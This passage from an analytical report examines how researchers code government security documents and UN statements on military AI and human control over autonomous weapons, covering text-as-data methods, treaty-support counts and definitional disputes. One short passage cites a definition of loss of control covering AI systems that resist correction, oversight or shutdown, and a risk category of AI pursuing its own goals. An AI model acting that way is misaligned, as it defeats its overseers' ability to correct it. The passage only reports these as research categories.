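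Briones Razeto and Jenne covered only members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, from 1990 to 2019. They recorded what type of document each country published, which security concerns it named and how much importance it gave them. They found no common framework, even among members of NATO or the European Union, and found the documents inconsistent and incomplete on how governments would carry out their policies. If that holds for passages on AI, most would count as aims on a scale of commitment strength, and few as rules with a responsible office.

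Neal has also studied the reasons governments give for publishing national security strategies. He used language models to analyse more than 2,000 official explanations, according to *Why do countries publish national security strategies?*, the British International Studies Association's notice of a talk he gave. The four main stated motives were strategic planning, transparency, responding to threats and international cooperation. Snider stressed consensus-building inside an administration, which is not among the four unless it counts as planning.

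### Naming a threat and giving it priority

In *Mapping the Evolution of Threat Perceptions in Global Security Documents*, Neal uses a semantic search to find threats across the collection. The search ranks sentences by how close they are in meaning to the query, so "climate change is a threat" can return a sentence about Samoa's vulnerability to natural disasters that does not contain the word "threat". Neal argues that the technique removes the need to check whether coders agree, which seems too strong. The software will return the same sentences every time, but Neal also says that an expert has to judge what level of similarity is significant, and two experts could set the cut-off differently.

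The technique would be riskier to use for studying human control than for studying threats. Models of this kind often place a sentence close to its negation because the two share nearly all their words. A search for "a person must approve each strike" might well return "a person need not approve each strike". Governments seldom write that something is not a threat, so the problem has little effect on Neal's results.

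About 70 per cent of the threats he identified are "non-traditional" ones, such as cyber-attacks, organised crime and climate change, and their share has grown over time. Briones Razeto and Jenne reported that traditional security topics had recently returned in OECD countries. Both findings can be right, since military threats could have become more prominent again in rich countries in the 2010s and still be a minority of all the threats governments list.

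Britain and the United States name the most threats. Most rich countries name significantly more than poorer ones, and some small states, including Costa Rica, which has no army, name none. Neal remarks that life is less secure in poorer countries, so one would expect them to name more threats if the lists tracked danger. He suggests that rich states may have more civil servants to write these texts or more international commitments, or that poor states may concentrate on a few urgent problems. Likewise, a ministry with a large policy staff will probably list more AI risks than a ministry with three officials, however worried each is.

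A study of climate change is the best guide to how AI would look in such a collection. *The Prioritisation of Climate Security* examined current documents from 94 countries. Of these, 84 per cent mention climate, but no country devotes as much as a quarter of its text to it. Most give it less than 3 per cent, according to the University of Edinburgh, and only five countries give it 10 per cent or more. In a 60,000-word white paper, 3 per cent is 1,800 words, or about four pages. Counting only which countries mention climate would therefore suggest near-universal concern, although the space they give it suggests that most governments treat it as a minor item.

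The amount of space a document gives a topic is a poor guide to the strength of a state's commitment, but it separates countries that a yes-or-no code would lump together. Wording can also mislead. Neal and colleagues found that countries ranked "partly free" or "not free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, use more peace terminology in their security documents than countries ranked "free". This does not mean that less free governments are more peaceful. Part of the explanation may be that states write more about activities they take part in, as the largest contributors to traditional UN peacekeeping do. Similarly, a state might pick up the vocabulary of human control from UN talks on autonomous weapons without changing its plans.

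The wording of strategies also reflects a country's status. In his Duck of Minerva article, Neal compared 45 preambles signed by presidents and prime ministers of democracies or semi-democracies. Only the American and British leaders write about shaping the world order. Seven Western European leaders acknowledge that the order is changing but do not propose to shape it, and 33 preambles barely mention the outside world. A strategy's call for global norms on military AI may therefore reflect a government's habit of addressing the world as much as any particular worry about the technology.

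### Measuring how states write about one another

The most elaborate study of these texts, Gannon's *Fighting Words* (2025), concerns relations between states. It compares strategy documents to the lists of top friends that people display on social media. Governments choose which countries to name, how early and how warmly, in front of allies, rivals and voters. Gannon's "affective salience" index combines *salience*, how prominent another country is in the text, with *affinity*, how favourably the text treats it.

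For the index, Gannon used 449 of the 819 documents in his catalogue. They come from 92 of its 112 countries and date from 1962 to 2024. He left out documents on a single subject, such as cyber policy or counter-terrorism, and general texts on diplomacy or foreign policy. He also left out everything not in English, which removed almost 200 documents.

To measure salience, his software cuts each document into passages and finds those that name a country, its capital or its people. It then calculates two scores for each country:

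first-mention score = (N − m + 1) ÷ N

frequency score = f ÷ f_max

A country's salience is the average of two scores, one for how early it is named and one for how often. The first score is (N − m + 1) ÷ N, where N is the number of passages that name any country and m is the position among them of the first passage that names this one. The second is f ÷ f_max, where f is the number of passages that name this country and f_max is the number that name the most frequently named country. A country that first appears in the fifth of 100 such passages, and appears in half as many passages as the most frequently named country, gets (0.96 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.73.

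Measuring affinity takes more steps. A rule-based program called VADER first rates the emotional tone of each passage from −1 to 1. Tone is a poor guide to attitude, because a sentence mourning dead civilians in Ukraine is gloomy but supports Ukraine. A textual-entailment model therefore classifies the passage as treating the country as a threat, as a partner or neutrally. Gannon flips the sign of the tone score where it contradicts that classification, then rescales the result to between −1 and −0.5 for threats, −0.5 and 0.5 for neutral passages, and 0.5 and 1 for partners. For example, a passage about a rival might use positive words like "security" and "cooperation" and get a tone score of 0.4. If the model classifies the rival as a threat, the score becomes −0.4 and, if the scaling is linear, ends up at −0.7.

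The row for Russia in Ukraine's 2017 document shows the whole calculation:

| Step | Score for Russia |
|---|---|
| First mention | 0.99 |
| Frequency | 1.00 |
| Salience | 1.00 |
| Tone | −0.02 |
| Stance | −0.94 |
| Affinity | −0.78 |
| Affective salience | −0.77 |

Russia scores 1.00 for frequency because it appears in more passages than any other country, and 0.99 for first mention because only Belarus, at 1.00, appears earlier. These average to a salience of 0.995, which rounds to 1.00. Multiplying salience by Russia's affinity of −0.78 gives the final score, with a small difference from rounding. Poland has a salience of 0.85 and an affinity of 0.55, which gives 0.47. The tone score, based only on emotional words, rates the Ukrainian ministry's writing about Russia as almost neutral three years after Russia seized Crimea, while the stance model detected the hostility.

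Gannon calibrated the affinity scores against human judgement. Four coders each saw sets of four passages, with the name of the target country, and picked the passages whose writers were most and least positive towards it. Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the middle two passages. Gannon combined the answers into a ranking, mapped it onto the scale from −1 to 1 and corrected the machine's scores with the method of Egami and colleagues. Comparing passages is easier than scoring them, since coders who cannot agree whether a passage deserves 0.6 or 0.7 may still agree on which of two is warmer. Researchers could use the same technique to rank passages on human control from firmest to weakest, with less argument over where each level begins.

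### What the index explains and predicts

Gannon trained a machine-learning model to predict salience from facts about each pair of countries, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. Its average error was 0.15, equal to the gap in salience between Russia and Poland in Ukraine's document. The best predictor was how much the writing country exports to the other, which mattered almost twice as much as the distance between their capitals. An index of the other country's material power also ranked high, while sharing a border mattered least. A conference abstract from August 2026, *A Text-as-Data Approach to the Strategic Performance of Interstate Relations*, describes the same salience index and a corpus of the same span and size, but attributes salience mainly to distance and material capabilities. The ranking of the predictors evidently depends on how the analyst sets up the model. In both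 versions, governments write most about countries that matter to them in some measurable way.

As one would expect, states write more warmly about partners in a defence pact than about other states, and more coldly about rivals. But this measure of affinity correlates only weakly with older measures of closeness, at 0.12 for similarity of alliances and 0.09 for similarity of UN votes, though those two measures correlate at only 0.22 with each other. Among NATO members in 2017, Lithuania wrote very positively about the United States, and France wrote negatively about Turkey.

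Gannon then tested whether the index predicts two outcomes in the year after a document appears. The first is the start of an international crisis with the two states on opposing sides, and the second is the number of visits by one state's head of state or government to the other. The table converts his estimates into the change associated with a 0.1 rise in the index, about the gap between Ukraine's 2017 scores for Lithuania (0.36) and Poland (0.47).

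| Comparison | Odds of a crisis | Number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 41% lower | 31% higher |
| With controls for power, distance and regime type | 42% lower | 15% higher |
| Same pair of states at different times | 10% lower | 8% higher |

The conversion depends on reading the crisis estimates as odds ratios, which is consistent with Gannon's description of the result and with the significance levels. His table labels them log odds, but then the significance levels would not fit, and friendlier wording would make a crisis slightly *more* likely, contrary to his description.

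Crises are rare, so these large relative effects are small in absolute terms. Judging by the size of the model's errors, roughly three dozen of the 14,508 cases led to a crisis, or about 1 in 400. Cutting the odds by 41 per cent lowers the risk from about 25 in 10,000 to about 15.

The last row matters most for anyone who wants an early warning, because it shows whether a change in a state's tone towards a given country precedes a change in events. Tone modestly predicts visits, and the evidence for this is firm. The estimate for crises is based on only 212 observations and would pass only a lenient test of significance. The first two rows mostly compare different pairs of countries, so they largely reflect familiar differences, such as the United States writing more coldly about Iran than about Canada and having more crises with it.

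The controls do not include earlier crises or visits, so a hostile passage may just reflect an existing quarrel, and a warm one may reflect a summit that officials had begun to plan. According to the 2026 abstract, the index predicts better than alliance similarity or UN voting, which strengthens the case that it adds information. Gannon's opening example weakens that case, since Ukraine's defence ministry commended the development of a strategic partnership with Russia in 2013, a year before Russia took Crimea.

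Gannon concludes that these texts are more than cheap talk, and his evidence supports this for statements about other countries. Passages on human control differ because they contain promises about the state's own forces that foreigners can rarely verify, whereas hostility between governments tends to become public. His affinity score would also work badly for human control. Passages about other states are already typically positive, except between rivals, and almost no ministry writes against human control, so nearly every country would score as a supporter. His salience formula would be easier to adapt, by replacing the country's name with "autonomous weapons", although the first-mention score would penalise any white paper that covers technology in its last chapter.

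### Who is missing

Poorer and less free countries publish less, so the authoritarian states in these collections may differ from those that did not publish. They may be more confident, more dependent on foreign partners, or keener to look respectable. If a study found that authoritarian states mention human control as often as democracies do, the finding would hold for those that publish strategies but would be weak evidence about the rest.

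Gannon also restricts his catalogue to documents in English. *Military Doctrines*, its country list, has four Argentine defence papers, from 1998, 1999, 2010 and 2015. Only the 1999 paper is in English, so Argentina's record in the index ends there. The remaining documents come from English-speaking states and from states that pay for translation, presumably because they want foreigners to read the text. This selection suits a study of how states present themselves to one another, but would bias a study of what ministries tell their own officers. The Edinburgh collection avoids the loss by including machine translations, but these contain errors that affect terms such as "control".

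For military AI, the most damaging of Gannon's selection rules is the one against single-subject documents, because it would exclude defence AI strategies and directives on autonomous weapons, which cover the subject in the most detail. Studies of civilian AI policy exclude them too. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies and left out any that covered one sector, giving the strategy of Canada's Department of National Defence and armed forces as an example. Canada's strategy would therefore be missing from both kinds of collection. Anyone who relied on either kind would find little about human control in war, and might mistake the effect of the selection rules for a lack of official interest.

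### Studies that code AI risk in government texts

A few studies have coded government texts on AI by country or regime type, though mostly texts on civilian policy. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identified twelve kinds of objective in national AI strategies. National security appears in 45 per cent of the strategies and international collaboration in 65 per cent. The security objective is most prominent in texts from the United States, China and states aligned with them. The coding does not distinguish between wanting an advantage from AI and fearing accidents, so a national security objective does not necessarily indicate concern about AI's risks.

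In a thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Söderwall and Telešova sorted the OECD's collection of AI policies by type of government. Governments of all four types wrote about ethics and digital governance. Beyond that, full democracies emphasised regulating existing technology, "flawed" democracies emphasised military development, hybrid regimes emphasised implementation, and authoritarian regimes emphasised research and a broader context of state control.

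The military finding is the most interesting for defence, but it does not show that flawed democracies in general lean towards military AI. Showing that would take a separate check of each country. A topic model pools all the texts in a group, so the countries that publish most dominate the result. The thesis uses the same four labels as the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which has rated the United States a flawed democracy since 2016. If the thesis followed that index, American documents alone could account for the military topic, because the United States publishes so much on defence.

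*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) read African strategies more closely, coding the strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union after considering and rejecting topic models and trained classifiers. Safety and risk is one of its four dimensions. It uses the category "development champions" for governments that treat AI mainly as an engine of growth and pay limited attention to risk. It warns that the texts often contain visionary language that may exceed what a government can soon carry out. The warning also applies to defence texts, because governments need test ranges, engineers and money to keep a promise of rigorous testing.

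The largest set of coded risk passages comes from American documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* covers 684 federal documents, active between January 2020 and January 2026, which a language model rated for 24 kinds of risk. The paper reports both breadth, the number of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those that describe measures against it in detail. None of the 24 risks directly covers human control over force, testing or escalation, but several are closely related.

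| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Unreliable AI comes up in 38 per cent of the documents, the loss of human agency in 9 per cent, and AI with goals of its own in under 6 per cent. Only about a quarter of the mentions of each risk lead to detailed measures. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on rivals to race, is mentioned nearly as often as unreliability but treated in detail in only one case in six. National security is the most frequently mentioned sector, appearing in 415 documents, 282 of which cover it in depth. American officials and legislators evidently write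 much more about AI and security than about machines escaping human direction.

It is less clear whose attitudes these figures reflect, because the corpus mixes laws in force with proposals. A bill that one member of Congress introduced and nobody else supported counts as much as a statute. The corpus also lacks classified texts, which are likely to include the most specific rules on weapons. The coding, done by a language model, has known faults too. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small base for rating hundreds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project, has since found that the chosen model tends to count a risk as covered whenever a document contains language about governance. That error would inflate the count of mentions most for bureaucratic prose, the style of nearly every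 defence strategy. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the numbers.

Repeating this exercise on defence texts from many countries would show which governments raise a risk, when they began to, and which neighbours or allies followed. Neal's team has found that security documents cluster more by region than by political similarity, so some of the language on military AI probably spreads the same way. Large collections are good evidence of such dates and clusters, but they don't show whether a ministry copied a phrase because it shared the concern or because an ally's text was convenient to copy.

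Choosing the category is also difficult because "control" means different things in civilian and military work on AI. Schwab and colleagues treat loss of control as one of two risks that mark a provision as being about advanced general-purpose AI. Their definition covers systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist oversight, and systems that improve themselves. Military lawyers who write about human control are usually concerned with who approves an attack. For example, an air-defence battery that fires without anyone's approval but stops at once when an officer switches it off is a standard case in the diplomatic argument over human control, but it would not count as a loss of control under Schwab and colleagues' definition.

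## Human control in national policies and United Nations statements

Governments have made most of their statements about human control over weapons in Geneva, at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. They have discussed autonomous weapon systems since 2014, and nearly all accept that people must keep some role in the use of force. Anyone classifying their statements therefore has to look for finer differences, mainly in the role each state has in mind and the weapons it is discussing.

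### Which states want a treaty

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) collects public statements from 97 countries that had given their views in a multilateral forum since 2013. It lists 30 of them as having called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which are weapons without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch itself campaigns for a ban.

The other 67 countries differed widely in their positions. Australia saw no need for a new treaty, while Cameroon had never commented on a ban. Belgium's parliament had passed a resolution endorsing a ban on use, but its diplomats had not explicitly proposed new law. Canada's prime minister had told the foreign minister to advance efforts towards a ban, although Canadian officials had not supported a treaty. Bolivia is among the 30 because of a comment in 2015, the only one it had made on the subject.

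In 2024 the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2013, summarised 58 of the replies in *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). It found clear support for negotiating a binding treaty in 35 replies and support for a standard of human control in 36. Individual states sent 49 of the 58 replies, and groups of states and bodies such as the European Union sent the other nine. Some or all of those nine may be among the 35, so between 26 and 35 individual states backed a treaty, or 53 to 71 per cent of the 49. Replying was voluntary, and governments that want a treaty had more reason to write. The Secretary-General's report summarised the views of 73 states, according to Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons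 Controls* (2024).

Later counts are higher. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a joint statement that Brazil delivered in September 2025 for 42 members of the Convention, which were ready to negotiate a new instrument but left open whether it should be binding. A year later 76 states favoured negotiations, 70 of them members of the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The newest count, from November 2026, is 98 states, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* omits "open to".

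| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Human Rights Watch | Countries that had called for a ban, out of those that had given views since 2013 | 30 of 97 |
| August 2024 | Stop Killer Robots | Replies to the UN that clearly support negotiating a binding treaty | 35 of 58 |
| September 2025 | Brazil, in a joint statement | Treaty members ready to negotiate an instrument, binding or not | 42 |
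| September 2026 | Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | States in favour of moving to negotiations | 76 |
| November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | States that support a binding instrument or are open to one | 98 |

The rows measure different things, so the rise from 30 to 98 may exaggerate how many governments changed their minds. Tracking named states is more reliable. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. All but Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were already on the 2020 list of states calling for a ban. Bulgaria did not support a treaty in 2020 but proposed an additional protocol in 2024. Some governments have clearly changed position, and the known changes so far are mostly among smaller military powers.

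Campaigners for a treaty produced every count in the table except Brazil's. They have an incentive to read ambiguous statements as support, and the November headline is an example. Their work is easy to check, though, because Stop Killer Robots keeps a public page on each state's position, and governments can object to their entries.

### What defence ministries publish

Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared six American allies for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She judged that France and Australia had "articulated" views on ethical military AI, Britain and Canada "emerging" ones, and Germany and the Netherlands "nascent" ones. These labels reflect how much each country had published by August 2021. She left out Japan and South Korea because neither had issued public views.

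All the frameworks she examined stress that machines should not replace people and that people remain responsible for decisions. She left autonomous weapons out of the study because other researchers had covered them well and because diplomats tend to lead on them, whereas defence ministries have more say over the ethics of other military AI.

Because of this division of labour, a country's position can look different in its defence publications and its UN statements. Australia was in Stanley-Lockman's most developed group, but its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General opposed a standard of human control over autonomous weapons, on the grounds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not expressly require one. A researcher would have ranked Australia among the leaders on the human role from its defence publications alone, but near the bottom from its UN submission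 alone. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general.

*The Very Long Game* is wider in scope, with 25 country studies that include China, Iran and Russia. The studies draw on expert interviews as well as open sources, so they can describe states that publish little. Every chapter follows the same outline, covering how the country thinks about, develops, organises, funds, uses and trains for defence AI. The studies describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024.

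None of those six headings is about human control, but the opening chapter says that defence thinking in almost all 25 countries assumes that humans must always control machines. This is an editor's generalisation in a passage about how to define AI, so it is weaker evidence than a code for each country. The chapter also finds that most countries describe the goals of defence AI in generic terms, such as faster decisions, and mainly want to improve what they already do. It warns that its summary sometimes treats a single project as a national priority.

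### Coding speeches

For *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), the InterAgency Institute, a digital think tank, coded individual statements rather than whole countries, using transcripts of the Geneva expert group's 2024 meetings. It coded what delegations said about putting human control into practice, with the stated aim of finding where the discussion was deadlocked. Stop Killer Robots funded the work.

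The InterAgency Institute's *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS* searched statements for about two dozen terms, such as "human control", "human oversight" and "human judgment", and kept only the sentences about human control. It then sorted these by four questions taken from earlier work by SIPRI and the Red Cross: who has control, over what, when, and how. The question of when has seven possible answers, from early research to the assessment after an attack.

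For each aspect, a coder gave the statement a number:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Supports putting this aspect of control into practice |
| 3 | Makes a proposal that depends on this aspect |
| 2 | Raises a difficulty and offers a solution |
| 1 | Raises a difficulty without a solution |
| 0 | Opposes |
| 98 or 99 | Unclear, or about something else |

The coders could not see which delegation had made each statement. Otherwise, they might have read a technical doubt from Russia as obstruction but accepted the same doubt from Norway as sincere. Some delegations may still have been identifiable by favourite phrases that regular observers would recognise.

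The numbers do not clearly rank support from weaker to stronger. A 3 means that a proposal logically depends on this kind of control, which is not obviously weaker support than a 4, so averages across the scale would mean little. A plain search for the listed phrases would miss the British spelling "human judgement". It would also miss "human-machine interaction", the heading under which the Geneva group agreed a principle in 2019, unless another listed term appeared nearby. Some terms used to sort the sentences, such as "use", appear in nearly any sentence about weapons, which is presumably why the coders needed a code for irrelevant matches. The description of the method gives no measure of agreement between coders.

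### Four ways to describe the human role

States that agree on keeping people involved disagree on how to say it.

| Phrase | What it requires | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica and others) | Effective control over the weapon, which some take to mean constant decision-making | People, usually with no post named | During use for Austria, at all stages for Costa Rica |
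| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (United States) | A weapon that allows people to exercise judgment, at a level left undefined | Developers, so that commanders and operators can judge | In design, with a separate duty of care in use |
| "Context-appropriate human control and judgment" (chair of the Geneva group) | Control and judgment that vary with the circumstances | States that develop or use the weapons | Disputed |
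| "Humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" (Japan) | Final authority, and answering for the result | People in general | No particular point |

A commander might send a drone to search a stretch of sea for half an hour and attack any naval radar it detects. The commander has chosen the area, time and type of target, but nobody approves the attack on a particular ship. The drone is not under meaningful human control if that requires a decision on each attack, but it may be if limits on area and time can count as control. It is likely to satisfy the American phrase, provided that its design let the commander set those limits and the commander took appropriate care. It could satisfy the Geneva phrase on an empty sea but not beside a fishing fleet. Japan's principle, taken alone, requires only that someone be accountable for what happened.

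Chile's 2024 submission recommends avoiding autonomous weapons in urban or densely populated areas. This restriction uses none of the four phrases, but it would limit commanders more clearly than any of them.

The American standard of appropriate levels of judgment comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, signed in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. According to a 2023 summary by the Department of Defense, the department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapon must first perform well under realistic conditions. A weapon can meet the design rule even if nobody exercises that judgment on a given day, so the duty of care has to cover that case.

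American officials left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the UN explained that the right level of judgment depends on the environment and on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. This flexibility has some merit, since a warship facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond and could be sunk if an officer had to approve each interception. But if the Pentagon alone decides what is appropriate, an outsider has no way to show that a weapon falls short. Tan regards "meaningful human control" as equally ambiguous.

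Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chairs the expert group in Geneva, put "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the group's draft, known as the rolling text, to bridge these positions. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states endorsed the phrase in 2025, partly because they see control and judgment as having different functions and it names both. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that an earlier draft, from November 2024, already described human control and judgment as essential to the use and effect of the weapons.

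Governments that agree on the wording still dispute whether existing law requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that it implicitly does, which would make a weapon used without them illegal today, even without a new treaty. The United States argues that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply with the law but not legal requirements, which would leave a state free to comply by other means. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would demand control at every phase from design to use. A coder who recorded only that a state accepted the phrase would give the same score to governments that disagree about whether it is binding.

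Japan's defence ministry published its Defence AI Vision on 27 November 2026. The previous policy stated that "human involvement must be ensured", and the new one sets out a principle of human command and responsibility. *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, presents this as stronger language on oversight. The new wording is stronger in that "command" means authority, whereas "involvement" could mean only entering coordinates. It is weaker in another respect, because the old wording required a person to take part, and a commander can bear responsibility for an attack in which no person did.

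Human responsibility is the least contested idea in the debate. In 2019 the members of the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The headline principle of the Japanese defence ministry's AI policy goes little further. A less prominent passage is more informative. In it, the ministry tells staff to keep human judgment in decision-making and to avoid accepting AI recommendations blindly. This addresses the risk that an officer will approve targets too quickly to consider them, which most statements on autonomous weapons leave out. In the same document the ministry commits to using more AI to speed up decisions, so the warnings about human judgment have grown firmer as the pressure on that judgment has grown.

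Translation makes detailed comparison harder. Canada's 2024 submission uses "human involvement" to cover both judgment and control, but in the English version of Japan's policies "involvement" is the weaker term that the ministry replaced. Researchers coding these documents should therefore use each government's own definition where one exists, and avoid ranking states by the English word.

### How the 2026 Geneva texts lost their detail

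The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, its report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It refers only to international humanitarian law, not human rights law, and so leaves out most uses by police.

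The Convention's review conference followed in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs its last two days. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the word "negotiate" was in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone after objections from Russia, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

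Løvold writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST confirms the result. The group drafting the instrument has until 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

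Drafts show that many governments wanted language on whether autonomous weapons behave predictably, but objecting governments kept it out of the adopted texts. Coding only the adopted texts would therefore suggest that governments have little interest in the issue. A consensus text is good evidence of the minimum that every participant will accept. National statements made before the bargaining are better evidence of what each government wanted, although ministries have negotiated over those too.

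### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A state's promise about human control covers only the weapons that fit its definition of an autonomous weapon system. Directive 3000.09 uses the usual definition, a system that selects and engages targets by itself after activation, including one that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition includes missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines, some of which have existed for decades.

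The Geneva group's 2026 characterisation is similar but applies to *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. States disputed each added word. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it because a weapon's effect depends on how it is used, and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include identification as a separate function, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Britain, New Zealand and Switzerland thought that selection already covered it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to states' interests in how many of their own weapons an agreement would cover. Lundgren and Wood think even the definition limited to lethal systems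 is too broad, because debris from a target hit by an interceptor can kill someone on the ground.

British doctrine once used a much narrower definition. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, it declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Hardly any machine of the time could have met that definition, so the declaration ruled out very little. Lundgren and Wood conclude that the ministry seems to have shaped the definition to suit the declaration. The ministry softened the definition in 2022.

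### China and the ban

In December 2016 China told other states that autonomous weapons raised considerable uncertainties under humanitarian law, and it cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. In April 2018 it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but later clarified that it meant a ban only on their use, which would leave states free to develop and produce them. Human Rights Watch listed China among 30 supporters of a ban, noted this restriction beside its name, and called it unsurprising from one of the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. By 2020 China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban.

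China had defined the weapons it meant in a working paper for the Geneva group's April 2018 meeting. A weapon had to have all five of these basic characteristics: a lethal payload, no human intervention at any point in the task, no way of stopping it once it has started, indiscriminate killing regardless of circumstances, and an ability to learn and extend its functions beyond what people expect. Armed forces have little reason to want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills at random, and the existing law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

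The radar-hunting drone described above would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive. But if its crew can call off its attack, it falls outside China's 2018 definition, so China's ban would not apply to it.

| State and date | What it wants banned | What happens to other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 2016 | Acquiring, designing, developing, testing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons | It wants meaningful human control at the centre of the negotiations |
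| China, 2018 | Using weapons with all five characteristics | No ban on development or production |
| Austria, 2024 | Weapons whose effects people cannot explain, predict or sufficiently control, and those that target people in violation of their dignity | Rules to ensure meaningful human control |
| Cuba, 2024 | Making, possessing and using fully autonomous weapons | Rules for semi-autonomous weapons, including drones |
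| China, 2024 | "Unacceptable" lethal autonomous weapons | A legal instrument on "acceptable" ones |

Whether a state supports a ban does not show how much its policy restrains its army. In 2018, Algeria, Austria and China supported a ban and the United States did not, so comparing states on that basis alone would make China look more cautious than the United States. But China wanted to prohibit the use of a kind of weapon that almost nobody would build, while the United States prohibited nothing and imposed design and testing rules on a very wide class of weapons. A comparison needs to record which activity each state would ban, how it defines the weapon, any rules for weapons outside the ban, and when it last repeated its position.

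China's 2024 submission to the UN proposed a prohibition on unacceptable autonomous weapons, modelled on the binding protocol on blinding lasers, and a legal instrument for acceptable ones. It would therefore also be a mistake to code China as an opponent of rules. On paper, the proposal goes further than the United States would accept. Its practical effect depends on where China draws the line between the two groups, which a coder cannot tell from the labels alone.

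China argued that general prohibitions and restrictions could undermine states' legitimate capacity to defend themselves, and that dropping the word "lethal" would complicate the talks and delay them further. It also said that states should try to prevent an arms race and should keep to the Geneva forum and its consensus rule. These reasons may be sincere, but they also suit China's interests. A narrow ban would barely constrain a country with an advanced weapons programme, and a consensus rule lets China block a wider one. The American reasons are open to the same suspicion, since a standard that varies with the context leaves the Pentagon room to build what it wants. However, the United States wrote its phrase into a directive, which makes the American wording better evidence of a working rule.

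### The 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned the department against a revision that would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

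The argument began when the Pentagon started requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded with coercive measures against the company in February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Both sides were using the term "fully autonomous weapons", and Tan argues that companies and the public cannot understand such positions while the term is so unclear.

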